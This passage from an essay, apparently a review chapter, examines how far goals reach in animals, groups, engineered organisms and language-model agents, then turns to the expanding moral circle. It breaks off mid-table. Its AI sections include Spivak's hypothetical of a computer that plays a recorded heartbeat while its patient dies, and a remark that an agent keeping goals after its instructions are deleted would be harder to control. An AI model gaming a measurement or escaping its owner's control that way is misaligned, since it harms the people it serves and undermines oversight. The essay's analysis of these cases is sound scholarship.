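Both 2019 versions exclude any event that is either far away or far in the future, so they imply that a dog cannot care about anything several miles away, whenever it happens. The 2022 versions exclude only events that are both far away and far in the future. A lost dog that finds its way home from five miles away is a counterexample to the 2019 caption but not to the 2022 versions.

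Doctor and colleagues cite no study for their figure. Levin cites three papers on the rat, but they show that it can remember and plan, not how far its concern extends. Experiments on foresight can give only lower limits on how far an animal's goals reach, and even those are in dispute.

### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Scrub-jays, members of the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known experiment in which each jay spent the first two hours of six mornings in one of two compartments. One compartment always had breakfast in it and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could not store any. On the sixth evening they unexpectedly received whole food and could enter both compartments. The eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items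 in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. In a second experiment, each compartment had a different food in the mornings, and the jays tended to store in each one the food it lacked.

The jays had never had a chance to store food there before, so they could not have learned this choice from earlier rewards. But they might simply have a habit of spreading food around, which would keep a thief that found one store from getting everything. A bird that avoids storing nuts where it has usually found nuts would behave the same way without thinking about the morning.

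Amodio and colleagues designed a timetable to distinguish between the two explanations. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation while two foods alternated from day to day. For example, if a bird's first compartment held peanuts on days 1 and 7 and macadamia nuts on day 4, it would be due to hold macadamia nuts on day 10. A jay planning for day 10 should store peanuts there, whereas a jay that evens out its supplies should store macadamia nuts, which had been rarer in that compartment.

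The six jays did neither. What they stored varied with the bird and the food, but not with the compartment, and they also showed no sign of planning in a simpler version with a single food. This is only weak evidence against planning in jays, because each bird had one test in each experiment, and in the first experiment one bird stored nothing and another stored a single nut. It is also much harder to learn two overlapping cycles than to learn that a compartment has no breakfast.

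A jay that stores food for breakfast may not know how far off breakfast is. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, researchers varied the wait before the birds could recover their food. The jays stored similar amounts for waits of 1, 25 and 49 hours, and in another test a wait as short as seven minutes made no clear difference. They may have liked all these delays equally, or they may not have represented the delay at all. If they did not, the breakfast experiments show that the jay wants food in a particular compartment, but not how far ahead its goal reaches.

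Some psychologists have proposed that only humans act to meet a need they do not feel at the time. But in some experiments, jays that had just eaten their fill of one food still stored it if they would lack it later. Amodio and colleagues point out that these birds went through several rounds of storing and recovering food, so they could have learned which choice worked. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis also object that the jays did not prefer the food that would become more desirable.

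### Apes and ravens that keep a tool

Tests with tools avoid one difficulty with stored food, because neither bonobos nor ravens instinctively save plastic tubes or stones. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call describe teaching three bonobos and three orangutans to free grapes from a container with a tube. They then blocked the container and let each ape choose among four objects before it left the room. An hour later the ape returned to an unblocked container, but could get the grapes only if it had taken the tube and brought it back. The apes succeeded in an average of 7 of 16 trials, with individual scores from 2 to 15, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. The best bonobo and the best orangutan also succeeded about half the time when they had to wait overnight.

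Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran a similar test on five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. They then had to pick the useful object among useless ones and keep it until the box or the person appeared. When the wait was 17 hours, they kept and used the stone in 16 of 18 trials and the token in 23 of 24.

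In another version, the tray also held a small treat that the ravens could eat at once. They chose the stone or token over it in about 74 per cent of trials when they had to wait 15 minutes for the larger reward, and in every trial when there was no wait. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the birds take the delay into account, which is better evidence of a future goal than the jays provide.

But training may explain all of this. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli told Science News that the apes had learned to use the tube and had no experience of the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". *Great apes can defer exchange* raises the same possibility about its apes, which had often earned food with the tokens they later saved.

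Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, shows how far this explanation can go. In his computer model, an animal's actions and the things it sees gain value from what usually follows them. After each action, the action's value *v* changes by

Δ*v* = 0.2 × (*u* + *w* − *v*)

where *u* is the inborn value of whatever comes next and *w* is the value that it has acquired through learning. The large reward is worth 6 and the small treat 2. Using the stone in the box brings the reward, so the box gains value. Picking up the stone leads to the box, so this action then gains value too. With these settings, picking up the stone becomes worth more than the treat after about six rewarded trials, and Lind counts at least eight in the ravens' training.

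The simulated ravens preferred the useful object, chose it less often when they had to give up a treat and wait, and chose it almost every time when there was no wait. They did somewhat worse than the real ravens with the stone. The model does not represent the following day, so success after 17 hours does not by itself show that a raven has a goal 17 hours ahead; its goal could be to have the stone now.

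A better test would remove the stone's future use without changing the raven's past experience with it. For example, a raven could watch someone take the box apart for good, then choose between the stone and a treat. A raven that had come to value stones in themselves should still take the stone, while one that wanted it for the box should take the treat. Mulcahy and Call tried something related by rewarding apes for bringing back the tool when there was no longer a task to use it on. The apes seldom brought it, which suggests they cared about the task. Lind finds this result hard to interpret because these were new animals and two of the four never attempted the problem.

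Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, gave 25 apes wooden boards that were useless until split into sticks, which makes success harder to explain by the value of a familiar tool. The apes had eight minutes to make sticks before a short period in which they could use each stick to release one grape. They made sticks in advance mainly when they needed them. But when eight grapes were waiting, they prepared fewer than two sticks per trial and made more once the grapes were within reach. The grapes were in view throughout, so the apes did not have to imagine them. The result is evidence that apes can pursue a goal some minutes ahead, well short of the 14 hours in the tool-saving experiment.

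### Winter stores and long flights

Many animals do things that benefit them much later than a raven benefits from its stone. Eurasian jays live through the winter largely on nuts they hid the season before, and some birds cross oceans to reach places with more food. If the cone were measured by how far ahead an action's benefits reach, a squirrel burying a nut in October would have a cone several months high.

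The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised young squirrels indoors on liquid food, with no soil and no other squirrels to copy. When he gave them nuts, they made digging movements on the bare floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and swept imaginary earth over it. They had never seen a winter, and they did not correct the failure when the nut remained in plain view. Squirrels bury food because natural selection favored those that did so, which left more offspring, and the squirrels themselves need no goal that reaches beyond the next movement.

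Some migrating birds can head for a particular place rather than just fly in a fixed direction. In the 1950s the Dutch biologist A. C. Perdeck caught over 11,000 starlings near The Hague during their autumn migration to northern France and southern England, flew them several hundred kilometres to Switzerland and released them. Young birds on their first migration kept flying in the usual direction, which now took them towards Spain. Adults turned north-west towards their usual winter home.

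Perdeck's experiment was in effect a disturbance test. The journey had the same distant benefit for both age groups, but only the adults corrected for the move. They were trying to reach a place, while the young birds were following a direction. Some of the young birds went back to Spain in later winters, so they had apparently acquired a different destination from their parents.

The cone includes the adults' destination but not the benefit the young birds were unknowingly flying towards, so an adult starling's cone is hundreds of kilometres wide, far wider than the one Levin drew for a dog. Its height is unknown, but the cone may be wide and short, like that of Pezzulo and Levin's honey bee, because shortening days can set off migration and a bird can keep correcting its course without anticipating the cold.

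### Bacteria that take turns and ants that choose a nest

Levin expects larger selves to work towards states further in the future, as he thinks joined cells do. In 2022 he listed three criteria for a self, each of which must be met on a larger scale than any single part could manage: it pursues goals, it has memories that combine the experiences of its parts, and others can reward or punish it. Groups of organisms meet these criteria to very different degrees.

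Bacteria often live in biofilms, dense colonies in which the cells at the edge get food first. Gürol Süel's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, found that the edge of a *Bacillus subtilis* biofilm stops growing every few hours, which lets food through to the starving cells in the middle. The cells coordinate by releasing potassium, which changes the voltage across their neighbours' membranes. Keeping the middle fed can reasonably be seen as a goal of the whole biofilm, and it spans a distance many times the 10 micrometres Levin gives for one bacterium.

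In 2017 the laboratory reported on pairs of biofilms that shared a food supply. When food was plentiful, each pair pulsed in step and competed for it at the same time. When the researchers reduced the supply, the biofilms began to take turns, one growing while the other paused. They then grew faster than they had when food was plentiful.

The biofilms could take turns like this without any agreement to share. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam can also settle into opposite swings, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665. Süel's group predicted the switch with a mathematical model of two linked oscillators, which did not need a goal of fair shares. We would have better evidence that the pair has a goal if, after someone starved one biofilm for a while, the other paused for longer until the first had caught up.

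Ant colonies make a stronger case. Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in cavities such as cracks in rock, in colonies that usually have no more than a few hundred workers. Nigel Franks, Stephen Pratt and their colleagues have worked out how a colony chooses a new home when its old one breaks:

1. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, then waits before recruiting others. The worse the cavity, the longer she waits.
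2. She leads one nestmate there at a time, and each newcomer makes her own inspection.
3. When a scout meets enough nestmates in the cavity, she stops leading ants and starts carrying them, which is about three times as fast.

Good sites gain ants sooner and so usually reach the threshold first, even if no ant has visited more than one site. Colonies can choose a better nest even when it is about nine times as far away as a poor one, and they may move again if they later find a better one. The colony thus reaches the same kind of result from different starting points and can correct a bad choice.

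A colony can choose better than a lone ant while pursuing the same goal. In 2012, Takao Sasaki and Pratt gave lone ants and whole colonies the same choices. With two nests to choose from, the lone ants did about as well as the colonies. With eight, half of them poor, lone ants often accepted a poor nest, whereas colonies usually found a good one. Ants and colonies alike were looking for a good nest within walking distance. The colony could handle more options, which matters for intelligence but does not widen the cone in Levin's narrow sense.

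### When a firm or a state has aims of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that statements about what a company wants or a government intends are sometimes literally true. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. A group is an agent if its organisation lets it do this as a group. Fishing boats from several countries may together empty a sea of cod, but they don't form an agent with that aim, because nothing coordinates their decisions.

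List and Pettit's main argument that a group's aims can differ from those of its members comes from voting. Suppose three councillors have to decide whether to build a sea wall for the year 2100. Each thinks the town should build it only if the answer to all three questions is yes:

| | Will the sea rise? | Would a wall hold? | Can the town afford it? | Build the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
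| Second councillor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third councillor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the council accepts each reason for the wall, but every member rejects the wall itself. If the council follows its votes on the reasons, it will build a wall that none of its members would have built. If it votes on the wall directly, it will contradict the reasons it accepted.

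List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of members' views if it treats all members and all questions alike and settles each question only by the members' views on that question. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view because of its other commitments, even when most members disagree.

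List and Pettit agree that the group consists only of its members and how they are organised, but they claim that nobody could predict the council's aim by asking each member about the wall. Someone who wanted to predict what the council would build, or persuade it to stop, would do better to look at its recorded commitments. By Levin's test of useful prediction and control, that is a reason to treat the council as an agent, even if one objects that the councillors chose the procedure and so the wall is still their doing.

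A firm also has Levin's other marks of a self. Its files combine what thousands of employees have learned, and a court can fine it. Its cone could be larger or smaller than its members' cones.

### Groups that look further ahead, and groups that don't

Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel is an example of a group planning beyond any member's life. The Finnish parliament backed the project in 2001. The plan is to spend about a century placing copper canisters of the fuel more than 400 metres down in the bedrock, then seal the tunnels and keep the waste isolated for at least 100,000 years. Nobody who voted for the project will see the tunnels closed. The engineers have also had to design for ice ages tens of thousands of years away.

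But the engineers individually hold the same 100,000-year goal. The organisation adds successors, money and legal duties, and one person could do almost nothing towards the goal without them. Levin credits individuals with goals that lie beyond their own deaths, so by his standard the most far-sighted engineer's goals reach as far as the project's. The organisation is better able to achieve the goal, and its goals probably reach further into the future than most of its employees' personal goals.

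Firms can be more short-sighted than the people who run them. In 2005 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives, most of them at publicly traded American companies. Around 80 per cent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project, even if this somewhat reduced the company's value. These executives could foresee the loss but would accept it because they expected investors to punish a missed target. They may not have acted as they said they would, but people seldom have a reason to exaggerate this kind of fault.

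Patient managers can make up an impatient firm. Suppose every manager discounts the future by 1 per cent a quarter (*γ* = 0.99), which gives an effective horizon of 100 quarters, or 25 years. Each manager also has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the job in any quarter, and the firm rewards only results that arrive while the manager is still there. The firm's effective discount factor is then 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, and its horizon is about 17 quarters, or just over four years, even though no manager has become less patient. If the firm instead paid managers for results that arrived after they had left, its horizon could return to 25 years with the same people.

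## How far the goals of engineered agents reach

Natural selection shaped squirrels and ant colonies, so it is hard to tell whether they have goals or only inherited routines. Engineers can now build agents with no ancestors that lived as they do. Some consist entirely of living cells, and others are computer programs that plan, use tools and work for hours without help.

### Frog skin that swims

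If a biologist cuts a small piece of future skin from a frog embryo and keeps it in salt water, the piece heals into a ball about half a millimetre across. Within days the ball grows cilia, tiny hairs that beat and drive it through the water. This ball is the simplest kind of xenobot, named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*.

Some xenobots have a history of selection, though it took place in a computer. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020) describes a simulation that kept the body shapes that moved best. Researchers then built those shapes from living frog tissue. Nobody designs or sculpts the ball-shaped kind, and no frog's ancestors lived as free-swimming balls of skin. But young tadpoles also use the cilia on their skin to glide through water, at the same speed, so swimming may be an old function of the skin in a new setting.

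The scientists behind xenobots disagree about them in separate commentaries in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023). Sam Kriegman writes that a xenobot sometimes turns round suddenly or circles an object as if examining it, but that a bundle of motors pushing blindly does the same when tipped over. Douglas Blackiston, who built the xenobots, compares them to wind-up toys. Levin, the fourth member of the team, says the team has not yet made any claim about how much agency xenobots have.

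Xenobots are best known for a kind of reproduction. When they swim among loose frog cells, they push some of the cells into piles, which can grow into new xenobots. Blackiston calls the process fragile because the experimenter has to set several conditions carefully. Making piles doesn't show that xenobots have a goal, since a snowplough also leaves piles without aiming to. It would be better evidence of a goal if xenobots went back to add cells to any pile that was too small.

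Healing comes closer to the control engineer's definition. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that researchers cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. The wounds closed within 15 minutes and the xenobots became round again. If the round shape is a set point, it is about 50 times as wide as the 10 micrometres Levin gives for a bacterium's goal. But Kriegman thinks cells sticking together blindly could produce the same result, and a disturbed drop of oil also becomes round again. A four-legged xenobot would allow a better test. If it regrew a lost leg instead of becoming round, stickiness alone could not explain the repair.

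Xenobots can respond to sound. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, found unusually high activity in genes linked to the perception of sound and vibration. When they exposed the xenobots to sound, the xenobots changed how they moved, while frog embryos of the same age did not. The team did not know this in 2023, when Kriegman wrote that xenobots showed no behaviour guided by sensing. To show that they also have a goal, the xenobots would have to move in a way that restored the vibration to a preferred level.

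Adding neurons to xenobots has not settled whether they pursue goals. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) put cells that would become neurons inside xenobots, which then swam along more complex paths. Xenobots given extra cells that were not neurons also showed a small increase in complexity, though it could have been chance, and those with more nerve growth did not reliably take more complex paths. A commuter also walks straighter than someone out for a stroll, so a complex path is no better evidence of a goal than a simple one.

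### Human cells that circle and mend

Anthrobots are balls of cells with cilia, each grown from a single adult human lung cell. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) examined 2,281 anthrobots and found that about half never moved. The rest moved consistently, and one swimming in circles had a 92 per cent chance of still doing so in the next half-minute.

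Anthrobots with cilia concentrated on one side tended to circle, while those with more even coverage tended to swim straight. Persistence of this kind doesn't indicate a goal, because the placement of the cilia can produce it, just as a rowing boat with oars on only one side keeps turning regardless of where its crew wants to go.

In a second experiment, Gumuskaya and colleagues let anthrobots fuse into clusters and placed ten clusters across scratches in layers of human neurons. Five stayed attached to both sides for three days, and under all five the neurons grew back and closed the gap. The rest of the scratch stayed open, and a piece of agarose, a jelly, had no such effect when laid over a scratch.

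The anthrobots therefore did something that a passive weight did not, but they did not find the damage themselves, and the neurons did the growing. A substance leaking from the anthrobots could explain the repair. If anthrobots have the goal of closing gaps, they should head for a scratch from a distance, stay while it is open and move on once it has closed. Gumuskaya and colleagues leave open whether anthrobots have preferences or can learn. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* (2021) had already called for tests that would place such constructs on a scale like the one Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed in 1943. The largest goal that any evidence so far supports for a xenobot is its own round shape. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues report in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) that anthrobots can heal themselves too,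 but they would need the same tests to rule out simple stickiness.

### Five principles from living things

Pezzulo and Levin think AI lacks much of what allowed living things to enlarge their goals. They start by defining intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. They add that living things can also take on entirely new kinds of problem, an ability they trace to five design principles.

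| Principle | Living things | Most present AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Maintain themselves, and act and learn from the start | People choose the data, tasks and rewards |
| Self-assembly from active parts | Grow from cells that have goals of their own | One central program runs on inert hardware |
| Continuous rebuilding | Replace their parts and reinterpret their memories | The design stays fixed, and new learning can erase old |
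| Use of physical constraints | Let physics do some of the work, as when gravity helps a leg to swing | Designs that exploit physical laws are still marginal |
| Pervasive signalling | Goals for a whole organ guide its cells | Connections and learning rules are mostly fixed in advance |

An experiment on frog embryos illustrates the last principle. Researchers gave a few cells the instructions for making an ion channel, which changed the cells' voltage and led them to start building an eye in an unusual place. When there were too few treated cells to finish it, they recruited untreated neighbours. The researchers specified an eye but not the steps for building it. Pezzulo and Levin call this kind of instruction a "prompt". It resembles asking a language model for a program without saying how to write it, except that the frog's cells also have small goals of their own.

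Parts with their own goals can also defect, as Levin thinks cells do in cancer. Pezzulo and Levin point out that "robot cancer" isn't a problem yet, because engineers give the parts of a machine so little autonomy. It might become one in machines built on Pezzulo and Levin's principles.

The principles may explain how life came to have large goals, but an engineer can simply write a large goal into a machine. A program that controls a city's traffic lights to keep average journeys below 20 minutes has a goal as wide as the city, even if it runs on one inert computer and never rebuilds itself. Pezzulo and Levin partly allow for this, saying that autonomy comes first in organisms but not necessarily in machines. They also acknowledge that AI is changing quickly, as developers let systems choose what to learn from and practise against themselves. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives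 research funding from a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

Pezzulo and Levin propose comparing organisms and machines by testing how flexibly a system solves problems, how far it can extend itself to new ones, and how much autonomy it has. One test would establish whether a system generates its goals or inherits them. They expect current generative AI to score well on flexibility within tasks people set, but lower on autonomy.

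### High in computation, low in agency

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Levin co-wrote, reaches a similar conclusion. One of its diagrams arranges animals, robots and AI systems by computational complexity, agency and how much they interact with one another. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, with a large gap between them and living things.

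By agency they mean a system's ability to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so that it stays in existence. They suggest a formula for it. Let *V* be how far the system is from falling apart, and *π* its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Its expected viability over a period *T* is

*J*(*π*) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ *V* d*t* ]

and its agency is |∂*J*/∂*π*|, or how much *J* changes when the policy changes. To simplify, let *V* be 1 while the system survives and 0 afterwards. Suppose a bacterium that swims towards food survives for an average of 20 hours out of the next 24, while one that swims at random survives for 5. Its choice of policy is worth 15 hours. A chess program will still exist after 24 hours whether it plays well or badly, so its choice is worth nothing.

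This is a real difference in what is at stake for the system, but not in how far its goals reach. If the owner decides to delete the chess program whenever it loses, its agency under this formula rises sharply, although its goal is still checkmate. Someone who will die within a day whatever they do has almost no agency under the formula, but they can still spend that day setting up a trust for their great-grandchildren, a goal that reaches many decades ahead. A machine's low position on the agency axis therefore doesn't mean that its cone is small.

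### What a language-model agent keeps correcting

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software that lets it plan, remember and use tools such as a web browser. One could draw its cone in at least three ways, with very different results.

An agent's cone covers the goals it can pursue, not everything it can discuss. A language model can write about the death of the Sun, some five billion years from now, but this does not enlarge its cone because it does nothing to prevent or prepare for that event. Similarly, the weather forecast did not widen the thermostat's cone.

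The length of the tasks an agent can finish is a more informative measure of how far its goals reach. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people on the same kind of work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour, and estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newer models have horizons well beyond an hour.

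METR designed the time horizon to measure ability, not the reach of goals. A model with an eight-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours, and its goal may extend no further than making a set of software tests pass. A long task can also have a nearer goal than a short one. Sorting a company's old invoices into a folder could take a person a month, while drafting a flood plan for 2080 might take an afternoon.

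The third way, which fits the definition best, is to find out which states the agent keeps correcting without a reminder. Suppose a town asks an agent to put the right opening hours on its library's web page. The agent does so and stops. If someone changes the hours by mistake a week later, the agent doesn't correct them, so the goal lasted only as long as the task. Now suppose the town adds a scheduler that starts the agent every morning with the same instruction. The agent then corrects the mistake the next day, and would also correct one made a year later.

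The same language model does the work in both cases, so the longer-lasting goal belongs to the whole system of model, scheduler and stored instruction, which together make up a self in Levin's sense. If the librarian has to notice each mistake and ask for a correction, the librarian is part of the loop too. A thermometer has a goal only as part of a system that includes a heater, and in the same way, the size of a model's cone depends on what else is in the loop.

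Agents still have trouble pursuing a goal through a long exchange. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites results from TRIP-Bench, whose tasks can involve 15 turns with a user and more than 150 tool calls. The agents succeeded at most half the time on the easy tasks and less than 10 per cent of the time on the hardest. An agent could have failed because it lost track of its goal or because it lacked the skill to reach it.

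Upreti and colleagues propose ways to tell such failures apart. To test memory, a researcher would insert facts that conflict with later ones, increase the distance between a fact and its use, and continue the session until it exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. To test planning, they would make the agent's tools return different kinds of error and see whether it changes its plan or repeats the same step. These tests, which have not yet been run, resemble the disturbances that could map an animal's cone. An agent that still corrected the original error after its early instructions were no longer in the text it could process would have a goal that outlasts its immediate context.

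### The patient and the heartbeat

Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, argues that machines lack something more basic than autonomy or memory. "Computers" were once people, often women, who did calculations by hand. Alan Turing modeled how they read, erased and rewrote symbols on a page, moved to another page and kept track of where they were. A machine that did only this could carry out any calculation with fixed steps. Turing's model left out why these people did the work, whether for their families, for the project or for love of mathematics. Spivak does not consider this a flaw, since Turing was studying calculation, but thinks it is a mistake to treat the model as a description of the whole person.

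For Spivak, to care about a thing is to see what it could become and to revise any particular goal or measurement that stops serving it. This is more demanding than a concern to relieve stress. Spivak imagines a computer in charge of a patient, with success defined as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by playing a recording of a heartbeat while the patient dies, whereas a nurse who discovered this would rush to the bedside.

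The recording, like the ice pack against the thermostat's sensor, shows that the machine's goal concerns only a measurement. The computer's goal reaches only as far as its microphone, while the nurse's reaches the patient and perhaps the rest of the patient's life. Asking how far a goal reaches can therefore test part of what Spivak calls care.

People sometimes fail this test too. The executives who said they would cut research to meet an earnings target were putting a measurement ahead of what it was supposed to measure. An engineer can also give a machine several independent signs of life to compare, which would make it harder to satisfy with a recording. The nurse and the machine may then differ only in degree.

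Spivak would argue that an AI looking after its own servers needs more than additional sensors. It would also have to want the servers to be well, so that a fault kept bothering it until it fixed the problem. Spivak admits not knowing how to build such an AI. An agent can have a cognitive light cone without wanting anything in this sense.

Spivak also argues from personal experience that language models do poor work unless someone keeps watching them, and that they return to an abandoned project only if a person calls them back. The first complaint seems outdated now that agents finish long tasks unattended. The second is often true, but a scheduler can also call an agent back, much as an alarm clock or a colleague reminds a person. Spivak would reply that somebody still chose the project and set up the scheduler.

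### When a goal is the agent's own

If a goal counts as an agent's own only when it has no outside source, few agents have goals of their own, because a bacterium's come from evolution and many of a child's come from its parents. Solé and colleagues describe experiments in which small robots joined groups of insects and swayed the group's decisions, even when the robots were in the minority. If engineers program such robots to prefer one shelter and the insects follow them into it, the group has a goal that came from the engineers, and the insects help pursue it.

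A more useful standard is whether the agent keeps a goal, and adjusts it when circumstances change, without anyone supplying it again. Jaeger would also require the agent to make and maintain itself, which no present AI system does. Researchers can test the weaker standard without first settling what counts as alive.

For example, an agent might look after the freezers in a seed bank, with instructions to keep one freezer's thermometer at −18 °C. Researchers could use simulated freezers and vary one thing at a time:

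- The thermometer keeps showing −18 °C, but the electricity meter shows that the freezer is off. An agent that investigates is protecting the seeds or the freezer, not just a reading.
- A freezer in another building, which the agent can control but its instructions do not mention, begins to warm up. If the agent acts, its goal is wider than its instructions.
- A part will fail in 10, 100 or 1,000 days unless the agent orders a replacement today. The longest delay at which it reliably does so gives a lower limit on the goal's reach in time.
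- The researchers delete the instructions and the notes the agent has made about them, then start it again. If it still protects the seeds, the goal does not depend on those instructions.

Besides the usual control trials, researchers would have to run copies of the agent with unrelated instructions, such as making an inventory of the building. If those copies also protected the seeds, the goal would probably come from the model's training. Comparing models trained differently could show which part of the training was responsible.

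An agent that passed the last test could more reasonably be said to have its own goal than any thermostat could. It might also be harder to control, because its owner could no longer stop it from pursuing the goal by withdrawing the instruction.

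## Whether a larger cone means concern for more beings

Levin links larger cones to kindness, although large goals can serve cruelty just as well. In Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he writes that people who enlarge their cones become "capable of greater compassion" because they can then work for the well-being of more creatures. By compassion he means practical care rather than a feeling of love. His claim resembles the older idea that moral progress means caring about more and more beings.

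### From the family to the animal world

In the second century, the Stoic philosopher Hierocles pictured each person at the centre of a set of rings, with the strongest duties to the people in the innermost one. The historian W. E. H. Lecky described moral history in similar terms in 1869, writing that benevolent feelings at first extend only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally affect how people treat animals. He thought education helped widen these feelings by strengthening the imagination, since people pity suffering only as far as they can imagine it.

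In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives reasoning a larger role. He imagines a woman who takes nuts that others in her tribe have gathered, but objects when they take hers. If they ask why, "because it benefits me" will persuade nobody. She might say that great warriors deserve more nuts, but then any equally good warrior deserves just as many, and she deserves fewer once her skill fades. To justify herself to the group, she needs reasons that don't depend on who she is.

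The same demand then applies to the group. If her interests don't count for more than her neighbour's merely because they are hers, it is hard to see why her society's interests should count for more than another's merely because the society is hers. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which people may step onto intending to go only a few metres and then find hard to leave before the top. He thinks this reasoning ultimately leads to equal consideration for the similar interests of all sentient beings, meaning those that can suffer or enjoy anything. He doesn't extend it to trees, because imagining oneself in the place of a tree "yields a perfect blank".

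Singer's historical examples show the circle widening unevenly. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks in war, but not to stop enslaving non-Greeks. In 1790 France stopped confiscating the property of foreigners who died there. Within a few years it limited this exemption to citizens of countries that treated the French equally well, and it dropped that condition only in 1819.

Consistency alone does not lead to impartial concern, however. People in every society could follow the rule "Everyone should put their own society first", and it favours nobody by name. Singer would accept it only if following it turned out best for all. In 1981 he rejected the idea that such a rule could be right whatever its results, partly because he doubted that moral truths exist independently of anyone's preferences. In the 2011 edition he says he has become more open to objective truth in ethics,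 which makes this part of the argument less secure.

### A larger self and regard for others

Singer describes a reasoner who remains one person among many and comes to give weight to the others' interests. In the account by Doctor and colleagues, joined cells instead serve a larger self that includes their neighbours. Both can lead to a great deal of help, so the difference is easy to miss when there is no disagreement.

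In Levin's account of cancer, a cell that stops working towards the body's shared goal is malfunctioning. He describes health as a state in which the body's higher levels shape the choices open to the lower ones, so that the parts solve their own problems in ways that suit the whole. He also writes that a cell would be horrified by even a glimpse of the goals of the person it belongs to. If a nation were a self of this kind, a citizen who objected to its plans would be malfunctioning too. Someone who has regard for others would treat the objection as evidence of what the citizen wants, and perhaps as a reason to change the plan.

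The two accounts also differ over sacrificing a part for the whole. Human hands begin as paddles, and the fingers separate because the cells between them die. Nobody thinks this is unfair to the cells. But a town that let some residents die so that the rest could have better-shaped streets would be doing something terrible, no matter how much the town benefited.

Singer's method of making decisions is closer to a merger than it looks. He imagines living the lives of everyone affected, one after another, and chooses the outcome he would prefer overall. In his example, a man has to choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to his sick father. Suppose the father would suffer 10 units of disappointment if the man missed the visit, while each friend would suffer 2 and the man himself 1 if he missed the dinner. Missing the dinner would cause 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 units in total, so he should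 visit his father. With five friends the total would be 11, so he should go to dinner, even though each friend would be only a fifth as disappointed as the father. John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up interests this way treats separate people as if they were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss in one part of life for a gain in another. One can therefore have regard for others without adding up their interests as Singer does.

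Many beings cannot merge with anyone. A joined cell that harms its neighbour is affected within seconds, but a factory owner who poisons a river may never feel any effect of what happens to the fish, or to people who drink from it a century later. The Buddhist idea of no-self, which gives nobody special attention, can extend to fish and future people, but it doesn't need a channel for sharing stress, so it has more in common with Singer's impartiality than with gap junctions.

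Shared stress may also fail to motivate help, because an agent can relieve it by breaking the connection. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students watch a woman called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. When the students could easily leave instead, about nine in ten of those who believed Elaine was like them took her place, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who believed she was unlike them. The students who believed she was like them were evidently not just trying to end their own discomfort. But Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that people help in such cases because they feel at one with the other person, which would make this an example of a larger self after all. Believing that Elaine was similar could have produced either concern for her or this feeling of oneness.

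### Measuring moral circles

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests matter to that person for their own sake. Early psychological studies treated each being as either inside or outside the circle. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that this misses the difference between granting a being some basic rights and feeling a deep personal obligation to it.

Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced a graded measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, in 2016. People place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, animals, trees and criminals, in an inner circle (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the boundary (0). Across six studies, people with higher totals were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of their own interests, and volunteered more. Kirkland (2022) used the idea to compare 36 countries and found that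 moral circles were smaller where people trusted one another less and perceived more economic inequality.

The most famous study of the subject, *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), compared liberals and conservatives on a series of questionnaires. A positive correlation in the table means that people who were more conservative scored higher.

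| Measure | People (approximate) | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Love of family | 3,360 | 0.07 |
| Love of friends | 3,360 | −0.07 |
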